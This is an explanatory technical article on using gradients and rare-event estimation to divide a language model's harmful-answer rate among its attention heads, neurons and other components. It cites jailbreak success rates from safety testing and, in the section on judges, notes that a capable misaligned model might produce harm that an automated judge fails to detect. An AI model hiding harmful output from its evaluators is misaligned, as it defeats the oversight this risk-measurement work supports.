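# Attributing a neural network's failure risk to its internal components with gradients

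## What it means to attribute failure risk to parts of a network

A neural network's aggregate failure risk is a single number that measures how often, or how badly, the network fails over a stated distribution of inputs. Attributing that risk means working out how much of it to assign to each component of the network, which can be as large as a layer or as small as a single weight. A developer with trustworthy scores for the components would know which ones to repair or monitor first. No established method produces these scores from start to finish, though most of the necessary techniques exist.

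*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. When the model always took its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to five of them (1.6%). The model contains about a thousand attention heads, small units that carry information between positions in a text. How much of the 1.6% can be attributed to any one head?

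The newest commercial models have failure rates of the same order under deliberate attack. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, attempts to extract help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Neither company releases its models' weights, so only the companies themselves could compute internal scores for these models.

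### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the standard design, in which each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back onto them. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

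Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each prompt. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position in the text, a head calculates how much to draw from each earlier position, then adds a mixture of their information in those proportions to the stream. A feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes one activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

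The forward pass runs a prompt through the layers. The backward pass starts from one output number, such as a continuous harm score that is higher when the answer is closer to failure, and applies the chain rule from the top layer down. This gives the derivative of the harm score with respect to every activation and every weight, and these derivatives make up the gradient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the derivative for a unit in a simple network as a sum over all the paths from that unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the non-linear functions along it.

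Treat a head's output as a single dial for the moment. If the derivative of the harm score with respect to the dial is 0.4, turning the dial up by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.004. For a change as large as switching the head off, the gradient gives only a straight-line guess. (A head's real output is a vector, and the gradient then has one entry for each number in it.)

### Sensitivity, removal and allocation

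The question "How much of the risk belongs to this head?" can mean at least three things, and people often confuse the answer to one with the answer to another.

One meaning is sensitivity, or which small change would change the risk most. The gradient gives this directly. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues define the influence of an internal neuron as the derivative of a chosen output with respect to that neuron, averaged over a chosen distribution of inputs. They prove that this is the only measure that meets a short list of conditions, one of which is that an input's influence in a linear model must equal its coefficient.

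Sensitivity doesn't account for how active a component is. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a small demonstration with a regression model. Plain gradients gave each of three linearly acting inputs a relevance of about one, so they failed to track what those inputs contributed to particular predictions.

The removal effect is how much the risk falls when someone sets the component to a baseline, a reference state such as zero or its average, and recomputes everything after it. For the Llama head, this means switching it off, sending the 313 requests again and counting the harmful answers. If the count drops from five to two, the removal effect is three requests, or just under one percentage point. The effect is negative for a head that supports refusals, because the count would rise without it.

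Removing a small group of components can sharply reduce a network's accuracy if they are the right ones. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the counterpart of neurons in such networks), by replacing filters' outputs with their averages. Doing this to the ten filters that its method ranked highest cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and doing it to twenty cut accuracy to 8%, while doing it to twenty random filters made no difference. A single attention head in a language model may matter far less. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, found that the best single head had under 7% of the joint effect of the feed-forward blocks, and that removing it flipped no answers.

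Allocation divides a total into shares that add up to it. Banks have long had this problem, since they hold capital against the risk of a whole portfolio and want to know how much of that risk each asset accounts for. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, calls the requirement that the contributions sum to the total "full allocation". Removal effects, the differences between the portfolio's risk with and without each asset, do not generally meet it. Tasche shows that for risk measures that are smooth, scale with the portfolio and reward diversification, these effects add up to no more than the total and can fall short of it.

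Researchers disagree about whether scores for neurons should add up to a total. Leino and colleagues see no reason to require this of an influence measure, and point out that only one of two well-known indices of voting power has this property. They are surely right about sensitivities. But a head's share of the 1.6% is a share of a total, and shares that summed to 3% or 0.4% would be hard to interpret.

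### When the total is a plain sum

There is one situation in which the distinctions hardly matter. Take an invented model in which only two heads affect the risk, with activations a and b, and

R = 2a + 3b.

Let a be 0.005 and b be 0.002, so that R is 0.016, the 1.6% of the Llama case. The sensitivities are 2 and 3. Setting a to zero lowers the risk by 2a, or 1.0 percentage point, and setting b to zero lowers it by 3b, or 0.6 points. These removal effects add up to the full 1.6 points, so they already form an allocation. Multiplying each sensitivity by its activation gives the same two figures, so one backward pass would have been enough to find the sensitivities, the removal effects and the allocation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that in a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, and switching a feature off removes the coefficient times the feature's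 value, so the difference between the two approaches disappears.

Even here, b ranks first by raw sensitivity and a ranks first by share. Ancona and colleagues give a financial example in which capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the next dollar should go into the second, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Deciding what to adjust therefore requires the coefficients, while explaining the total requires multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested.

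The agreement also depends on the baseline being zero. If the reference state for a were an average value of 0.001, removing a would lower the risk by only 2 × (0.005 − 0.001), or 0.8 points. The other 0.2 points would remain in the baseline risk and be attributed to neither head.

When the total is a non-linear function of the parts, attribution methods give different answers. Ancona and colleagues compared four scoring methods based on backward passes with one that removes inputs one at a time. They tested whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group. They proved that the five methods pass for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give identical scores. Intuitively, one score per input cannot capture effects that inputs produce only in combination, and the same is true of scores for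 heads and neurons.

### Where the non-linearity enters

Some of the nonlinearity that makes gradients accurate only for small changes comes from the network itself. The weights that an attention head gives to different positions must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. A neuron's activation function is nearly flat on one side and rises on the other. On the flat side the gradient is close to zero, although a large enough change in the input would switch the neuron on. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe gradients as a local proxy and recommend checking them by intervention.

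Depth further complicates attribution because later components compute their outputs from the sum of the earlier ones' outputs. The direct contributions of the heads in a layer add up exactly to the contribution of the layer's attention block, but this sum can miss the heads' effects on later components. In the sign-error study, the late heads of Gemma, an open model from Google, have a direct contribution of zero, yet removing them still changes the margin between the two answers because they act through later feed-forward blocks.

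Components can also substitute for one another. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, using two rankings to choose the order. One ranked pixels by the effect of removing each alone. The other used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The first ranking lowered the network's output faster at first, but integrated gradients worked better after about twenty pixels. The researchers suggest that removing a single pixel from the middle of the image matters little while its neighbours remain, but removing several together matters more. The size of this effect varies between networks. In the same experiments, a very shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed.

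The other source of non-linearity is the step from outputs to a risk figure, which would remain even if the network were linear. The judge that Angell and colleagues used scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Suppose an answer would score 0.25 without either of two heads, and each head adds 0.25. With both heads, the answer scores 0.75 and counts as a failure. Removing either head lowers the score to 0.5, which is below the threshold. Each head therefore has a removal effect of one failure, and the two effects add up to two, although only one failure occurred. Because the threshold is sharp, the gradient of the failure count is zero almost everywhere, so a usable gradient needs a smoother definition of risk.

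Repetition also keeps the risk figure from rising in proportion to the chance of failure per query. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but when Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and users send a million independent queries a day, the chance of at least one failure that day is about 63%. Doubling the chance per query doubles the expected number of failures but raises the chance of at least one only to about 86%. Averaging over a fixed set of prompts doesn't cause this problem either, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

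### Three literatures, partly joined

The methods for scoring components come from network attribution, which began largely with identifying the pixels or words that drive a prediction and later extended to neurons and attention heads. The methods for measuring the total risk come from rare-event estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand for small language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the failure probabilities of individual queries to forecast risks at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines risk jointly by the model, the performance measure and the input distribution, without examining the model's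 internals. Some work on rare events does use the internals. Wu and Hilton use gradients to find input tokens that make a rare output likelier, and Angell and colleagues shift activations to make harmful answers common enough to count. Both use them to estimate the total better, not to divide it among components. The rules for dividing a total come from finance, where a portfolio's risk is divided among assets whose profits and losses actually add up.

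Two papers come close to combining these ideas. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (Merz, Richman and colleagues, 2021) applies a tool from financial risk measurement to neural networks. The method multiplies each input by its gradient and averages the product over the cases whose prediction sits at a chosen quantile, such as the worst 1% mark. The result matches the sensitivity of value-at-risk, a standard risk measure in banking. These contributions and the intercept add up to the quantile, exactly in a linear model and approximately in others. The method scores only the network's inputs, not its internal components.

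*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) scores internal neurons. For each type of risk, it uses the probability of particular tokens as a proxy and applies integrated gradients to that probability over 200 prompts. It then ranks the neurons, intervenes on the top 0.1% to 5%, and measures how far the probability of the risky tokens falls. These steps are most of what is needed to answer the Llama question. But the paper uses the scores to choose candidate neurons for the intervention, and they are based on a token probability, which is quite different from the share of requests that end in a harmful answer.

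## Defining the failure risk so that it has a usable gradient

The 1.6% figure for Llama-3.1-8B depends on Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, the judge that scored the answers, and the rule for selecting the model's words. Any gradient of the risk depends on the same choices. This count has no useful gradient, but other definitions of the risk do, though they have drawbacks.

### Three ways to put a number on failure

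Suppose a prompt x comes from a stated distribution, the model gives the answer y with probability π(y), and a judge gives y a harm score h. The failure probability is the chance that y counts as a failure. For a fixed prompt, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes such a probability as the average of a function that equals 1 on the outcomes of interest and 0 otherwise. When h has several grades, expected harm is the average of h. The tail mean is the average of h over a fixed worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%.

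In an invented example, 1% of model A's answers have a harm of 1, and 4% of model B's answers have a harm of 0.25. All other answers have a harm of 0, so both models have an expected harm of 0.01. If an answer fails when its harm is at least 0.75, A fails 1% of the time and B never does. The mean harm of the worst 1% of answers is 1 for A and 0.25 for B.

The failure probability leaves out how severe the failures are and how close the other answers came to failing. Expected harm combines frequency and severity, so a developer who looked only at that figure could not tell frequent mild failures from rare severe ones. The tail mean covers only a chosen fraction of the worst answers and ignores the rest. It can also stop changing when answers are scored only as pass (0) or fail (1). Once 1% of answers fail, the mean of the worst 1% is 1, and it is still 1 if failures rise to 20%. An advantage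 of the tail mean is that finance already has rules for splitting a portfolio's tail mean into contributions from its holdings.

Researchers also differ in what they treat as random. Wu and Hilton have the model pick its most probable token every time, so only the prompt varies. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* fixes the answering rule, as Wu and Hilton do, and draws prompts from an artificial distribution built with the help of a second language model. Changing the second model changes the probability of the same behaviour, so the results are reference values, not rates to expect in real use.

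The estimated risk can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. If a developer averages the failure probability P over prompts to get one aggregate risk R, and the prompt set contains only the original question, a component that matters only for the reworded question will receive almost no share of R.

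Angell and colleagues point out that judge models can make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that a judge doesn't detect. If a judge's verdicts define the risk, its gradient would identify the components that influence those verdicts, even when the verdicts are wrong.

### Why a pass/fail label gives no gradient

Part of the trouble is the threshold. A smooth curve can replace it. Instead of counting an answer as 0 below a score of 0.75 and as 1 from there on, one can count it as

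1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 0.75)/s)),

which climbs from 0 to 1 over a range that s controls. Take an answer that scores 0.6 on a judge with continuous scores. With s = 0.01, the slope of the curve at that point is 0.00003, which is hardly better than zero. With s = 0.05 the slope is about 0.9, and the answer counts as 5% of a failure. With s = 0.2 the slope is 1.1, but this acceptable answer now counts as 32% of a failure, and the total no longer resembles a failure rate.

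The other problem is that a judge scores text. If the model always picks its most probable word, a small change in an attention head shifts the probabilities slightly but leaves the top word the same. The judge then receives the same answer and returns the same score, so the score's gradient with respect to the head is zero even if the judge is perfectly smooth.

One remedy is to compute the harm score before the model picks any words. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, a failure occurs when one target token gets a higher score than every other token. The gap between the target's score and the highest other score changes smoothly with the activations, and it becomes positive exactly when the failure occurs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the probability p that a response begins with an offensive word, on the scale −log(−log p). A prompt with p of one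 in a thousand scores −1.9 and one with p of one in a million scores −2.6, so the scores separate the prompts even if neither has ever produced a failure.

The scale affects the size of the gradient. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks by the factor 1 − p as the model becomes confident in the token, while the gradient of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), does not shrink in this way. On a single prompt, switching scales multiplies every component's score by the same number and does not change their ranking, but it can change the ranking when a developer adds up scores across prompts.

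This remedy is weak because it replaces the failure with something narrower. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handcrafted harmful answer to stand in for a query's risk, and Angell and colleagues criticise their forecasts for this. That probability is at most a lower bound on the probability of harm, since the model may have thousands of other harmful answers it could give. A head that makes one wording more likely may also have no effect on the others.

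### Differentiating the probabilities of answers

A different remedy keeps the judge and the full answers. The text of an answer can't change by a small amount, but the probability of that text can. For one prompt, the expected harm is the sum of π(y)h(y) over every possible answer y. Changing the model changes π and leaves the harm of any given text alone, so the gradient of the expected harm is the sum of h(y)∇π(y), where ∇ stands for the gradient. By the chain rule ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and therefore ∇π = π∇ log π. Substituting this gives

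∇E[h] = Σ π(y) h(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[h ∇ log π],

where E is the average over the model's own answers. The gradient of expected harm is the average of harm times the gradient of log-probability.

Reinforcement learning uses this identity to train models, where it is called the policy gradient. To use it for attribution, a developer samples an answer, has the judge score it, and runs one backward pass from the answer's log-probability (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities). The developer then multiplies the resulting gradient by the score and averages over many answers. The judge can be another language model or a person, because the method doesn't require differentiating the judge. If h is a pass/fail label, the average estimates the gradient of the failure probability itself, without smoothing the threshold.

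We can take the gradient with respect to either a weight or a multiplier on an attention head's output. The multiplier is normally 1 and applies at every position of every answer. It is convenient because it is a single number shared by all answers, whereas the head's activations differ from one answer to the next.

The identity requires the model to choose its words at random, but Llama-3.1-8B did not do this when the 1.6% was measured. To get a gradient, one would have to use the setting where Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and divide the average failure probability measured there among the model's components.

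### Comparing failing answers with acceptable ones

For a single prompt with failure probability P, let F be the average of ∇ log π over the failing answers and A its average over the acceptable ones. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove two facts about averages like these. The gradient of an outcome's probability is that probability times the average for the outcome, so

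∇P = P·F.

And since the probabilities of all outcomes always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero:

P·F + (1 − P)·A = 0.

Arora and colleagues work with three outcomes: success, error and a safe fallback. With only two, one more line of algebra is enough. Split P·F into (1 − P)·P·F and P·P·F, then use the zero-sum fact to replace the P·F in the last term with −(1 − P)·A:

∇P = P(1 − P)·F − P(1 − P)·A = P(1 − P)(F − A).

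Suppose a prompt fails 2% of the time, and for one head's dial F is 4.9 and A is −0.1. The gradient of the failure probability with respect to that dial is then 0.02 × 0.98 × (4.9 − (−0.1)) = 0.098, so turning the dial up by 0.01 would raise the probability by about 0.001, from 2% to 2.1%. The shorter formula P·F gives the same gradient.

The longer formula is useful because it contrasts failing answers with acceptable ones. Many heads help produce any fluent answer, harmful or not. When a head makes both kinds of answer more likely by a similar amount, the subtraction removes most of its effect, even if the developer has only a few answers of each kind. OpenAI's researchers have scored components with a contrast between paired completions. The developer can get the same result by subtracting the average score from each answer's score before multiplying. Failing answers then get a weight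 of 1 − P and acceptable ones a weight of −P, and the average is P(1 − P)(F − A). Arora and colleagues' training algorithm also subtracts the batch average from each answer's weight.

*RL2ML* (2026) uses the fact that the average log-probability gradient over successful samples is the gradient of log p, where p is the chance of success. By the same reasoning, F is the gradient of log P, A is the gradient of log(1 − P), and F − A is the gradient of the log-odds of failure. Without the factor P(1 − P), F − A therefore ranks components correctly for one prompt but weights prompts wrongly when one sums over them.

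That factor is 0.25 for a prompt on which the model fails half the time and about 0.0001 for one on which it fails once in 10,000 tries. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient of expected reward also shrinks as one outcome becomes nearly certain, and they found that this can ruin training. In a maze task where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and retreating to a safe square earned 0.3 or more, the model soon did nothing but retreat. They fixed this by training on log-probabilities, whose gradients don't shrink in the same way near bad outcomes. For attribution, though, the small gradient is correct, because a component that raises a one-in-10,000 risk by a tenth adds only one failure per 100,000 answers.

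Graded scores also work, with each grade's average gradient weighted by the grade and its probability. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy gradient to attribute a judge's scores to groups of weights inside a model. The method learns which weights to rank highest, so the scores it gives them are not the gradient of a failure probability, but it shows that a judge's scores for whole answers can guide a search inside the network.

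### An average of logarithms is not an average risk

Averaging log-probabilities over prompts keeps the gradients large when failures are rare, but it gives the gradient of a different quantity from the risk. Suppose one prompt fails with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.0005. Raising the first probability by 10%, to 0.55, raises the average risk by 0.025, while raising the second by 10%, to 0.00055, raises it by 0.000025. Either change raises the average log-probability of failure by 0.048.

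This can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose one head raises the failure probability of the riskier prompt by 1%, and another raises that of the safer prompt by 50%. The first head adds 20 times as much as the second to the average risk, but the second adds about 40 times as much as the first to the average logarithm of the risk.

Researchers in reinforcement learning know this difference well, though they work with the probability of success instead of failure. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient of a log-probability contains a factor of one over the probability, which gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare. Sampling changes these weights. According to *SERA* (2026), a common estimate from N answers per prompt multiplies the log-probability gradient by 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1) on average, where p is the probability of success. With 64 answers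 per prompt, a prompt with p of 0.5 keeps practically all of its gradient, and a prompt with p of 0.0005 keeps 3%. The sum over prompts therefore follows neither the gradient of the average probability nor that of the average log-probability.

Wu and Hilton worry about inputs that are rare in testing but become common in use, for instance because an attacker chooses them. This is a reasonable motive for giving rare failures extra weight, but a developer with this concern can give such prompts more weight in the stated distribution, where others can see and dispute the choice. Taking the logarithm after averaging doesn't change any component's share, because the gradient of log R is the gradient of R divided by R.

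### When almost no sample fails

If a prompt produces a failure once in 10,000 answers and a developer samples 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. If every answer in the batch scores zero, the estimated gradient is zero for every component. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in training, where a prompt with no correct answer among its samples contributes no gradient under four common methods. When the batch contains a failure, it usually contains only one. The developer would then overestimate the failure probability tenfold, and the scores of all thousand heads would reflect the wording of that one answer.

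One could instead estimate F directly by dividing by the number of failures found. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that an estimator of this type is unbiased only conditional on finding at least one hit. Taking more samples improves the estimate slowly. A million answers would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate P to within roughly 10%, but the gradient would be less certain because failing answers differ from one another. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) says that about a million samples are needed just to estimate how often a one-in-100,000 event happens.

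Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. The developer draws answers from a substitute model q that fails more often, and multiplies each answer's score by a weight π(y)/q(y), which is the answer's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of P as long as the substitute can produce every failing answer that the real model can. If half of the substitute's answers fail and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, then 500 samples contain about 250 failures, with an average weight of 0.0002.

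The same weights work for the gradient, since

∇P = E over q of [(π/q) · h · ∇ log π].

The backward pass has to run through the real model, because the substitute only supplies the text. Uneven weights can make the results depend on very few answers. If one of the 250 failing answers has a weight of 0.05 and the others have weights near zero, that answer accounts for nearly all of the one in 10,000 estimate and of every head's score.

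Rare-event methods were applied to neural networks before they were used this way. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) used a classifier's gradients to estimate how often it fails when its input is randomly corrupted. In 2024 Wu and Hilton compared methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each method 65,536 model calls. They tested importance sampling, here applied to inputs rather than answers, against extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimates the probability from the tail of the fit. Their better extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 observations would yield over four billion artificial ones.

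Both approaches performed better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling performed best on average. But Wu and Hilton give an example that importance sampling cannot handle. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to these small models and judged importance sampling less favorably. For the rarest tokens, it often found no triggering input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure was undefined at zero, so they used a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. The best method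 depended on whether underestimates mattered more than overestimates. The zeros are probably the bigger problem for someone who needs a gradient, because an estimate stuck at zero cannot be used to rank a network's components, whereas one that is too high by a constant factor still can.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to chat models of ordinary size. They estimated failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request, leaving out requests for which none of the 10,000 failed. This is a good check on moderately rare failures, although ten failures in 10,000 answers still leave a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. 10,000 answers are far too few to check the smallest values they report, such as five in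 a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.

Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of a substitute. Their method writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The estimate is unbiased for any sorting rule, though a bad rule makes it less precise. The same argument applies to any quantity computed from a finished answer, including h∇ log π, so the method could also estimate gradients. However, copied answers share their opening words, so 100 failing answers may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

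*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a similar series of intermediate thresholds, but over prompts. If one prompt in ten passes the first of four rising thresholds, and one in ten of the remaining prompts passes each later one, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000, yet no step involves an event rarer than one in ten. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated the probability of extremely long answers from twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method doesn't use the model's internals, so it provides no gradient for dividing the total risk among components.

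### Risk estimates that need no observed failure

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk score that will occur in use. Their method plots the highest scores in an evaluation set against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher. The points often lie close to a straight line, and extending the line predicts the scores of rarer prompts. Because the scores are smooth functions of the weights, the line is too, so the forecast has a gradient even if no evaluation prompt has led to a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum study this forecast and use the derivative of the line's error to fine-tune models.

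The forecast is of limited use for attribution because it concerns the worst single prompt, not the average risk R, and because only the top few scores, often ten, determine the line. A component that is inactive on those prompts gets an attribution score of zero. On real user prompts flagged for toxicity, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that this happens when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. For the same reason, the gradient would miss the components that such inputs activate. Fine-tuning on the forecast error reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but it produces a different model and doesn't explain the original one.

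The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has gone furthest in doing without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compute a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. They start with the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the inputs, and work out how each layer changes them. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms the statistics by a simple rule. For the non-linear activation functions, they use the first few terms of a series.

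The last layer returned 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of a rare event. A hard threshold like this makes the gradient useless on individual inputs, but here the calculation averages over a smooth distribution of inputs before differentiating, and the share of that distribution above 3 changes smoothly with the weights. With as much compute as 5,695 random samples, the method's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, 100 times rarer than that many samples could resolve. It continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling to resolve.

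Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so one could compute how sensitive a failure probability is to each weight without having seen a failure. Wu and colleagues used the derivatives to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. But their guarantees hold for wide, untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the calculation did worse than sampling at the width they tested. They think extending the method to trained networks would probably require access to the training history, to separate the structure that training put into the weights from the remaining randomness.

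## Choosing the components and the state they are compared with

Before scoring anything, a developer must decide which parts of the network count as components and which baseline to compare each one with. Changing either choice can turn a positive score negative.

### Units from layers to weights

Gemma 2 2B, a small version of Google's Gemma, has 2.6 billion weights and 26 layers, which contain 208 attention heads, 26 feed-forward blocks and 239,616 neurons. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them, so scoring more components takes little extra compute, but checking the scores takes more runs as the number of components grows. Removing each head and block in turn takes 234 runs per prompt, and removing each neuron in turn takes nearly 240,000.

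Large units, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, matter consistently from one prompt to the next, but they also matter for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this consistency in five models of up to four billion weights, on six tasks, including two-digit addition and science questions. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units with the highest gradient-based scores. They counted a unit as recurring if it was selected for at least half of a task's prompts. Recurring units made up a median of 89% of a prompt's top 10% among heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 4% among neurons.

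Li and Subramani then switched off the recurring units. When the units were heads or blocks, switching off another task's units lowered accuracy about as much as switching off the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they were neurons, switching off the task's own lowered accuracy by 29 points more. A feed-forward block with a large share of the failure risk may therefore be one that the model uses for every answer, harmful or not. Neuron scores are more specific, but a neuron that matters for one harmful request may not matter for the next, so averaging over requests can leave thousands of neurons with a tiny score each.

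The number of components that influence a prediction varies between networks. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) found in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that removing an average of 3.7 well-chosen filters, out of 5,484, changed an image classifier's prediction. In a classifier of written reviews, a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction.

A developer can score neurons and still report results for blocks, because a block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and so the neurons' first-order scores add up exactly to the block's first-order score. The effects of removing individual neurons don't add up to the effect of removing the block in the same way.

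Neurons are often hard to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to separate these concepts. It rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few learned directions, or latents, chosen from many thousands. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable neurons and latents were, and the latents scored significantly higher. In a small model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half.

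Much of this gap seems to come from the definition of a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of a block's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Using the activations inside the block in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about a hundredth as many units as with the output coordinates. With a better gradient rule as well, about 200 neurons explained nearly all of the verb choice, roughly matching latents. Li and Subramani also found little difference in Gemma, where latents were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent, though there were a tenth as many to inspect. They tested latents in only one of their five models, mainly because training an autoencoder for every layer takes a lot of compute.

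Unlike neurons, which are part of the architecture, latents depend on the autoencoder's training, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating maps built from latents as hypotheses about the computation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves an extreme case of the problem. If activations always lie along one direction v and vary only in size, infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly, and the latents of one can be almost at right angles to those of another. The proof uses pairs of latents that lean away from v in opposite directions, so that their parts perpendicular to v cancel when both are active.

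This can make individual scores almost meaningless. Suppose the two latents each point 80 degrees away from v, one leaning towards some direction u and the other leaning the opposite way. For an activation of size 1 along v, each latent supplies 0.5 along v, while one supplies 2.8 along u and the other supplies −2.8. If the harm score rises by 1 for each unit along v or u, the latents' first-order scores are 3.3 and −2.3. In another autoencoder, whose latents lean along a direction that doesn't affect harm, each latent would score 0.5. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, and both autoencoders reconstruct the same activation perfectly.

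Real activations vary in many directions, which limits this freedom, but training still leaves some. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. When a latent in one autoencoder could be matched in another, the match was mostly a combination of several latents. A developer who uses latents should probably repeat the analysis with a second autoencoder before trusting any one latent's score.

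Individual weights, the smallest components, suit aggregate risk because they don't change between prompts, but billions of separate scores are of little use to a person. Researchers therefore group weights, for example into the rows of each weight matrix, as Arora and colleagues do in their Matryoshka method.

### Why scores from successive layers can't be added

In a chain of two layers with one component each, the first component has an activation a = 2. The second computes b = 3a = 6, and the harm score is R = 0.1b = 0.6. The baseline for both components is zero.

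The gradient of R with respect to b is 0.1, so the second component's score is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The gradient with respect to a is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the first component's score is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Both scores are correct, since setting either component to zero removes all of the harm. But they add up to 1.2, twice the total harm, because they measure the same signal at two points on its way to the output. In a chain of ten such layers, the scores would add up to 6.

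Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that their path-integrated scores for the components of any single hidden layer sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Adding the scores from two layers therefore counts that difference twice.

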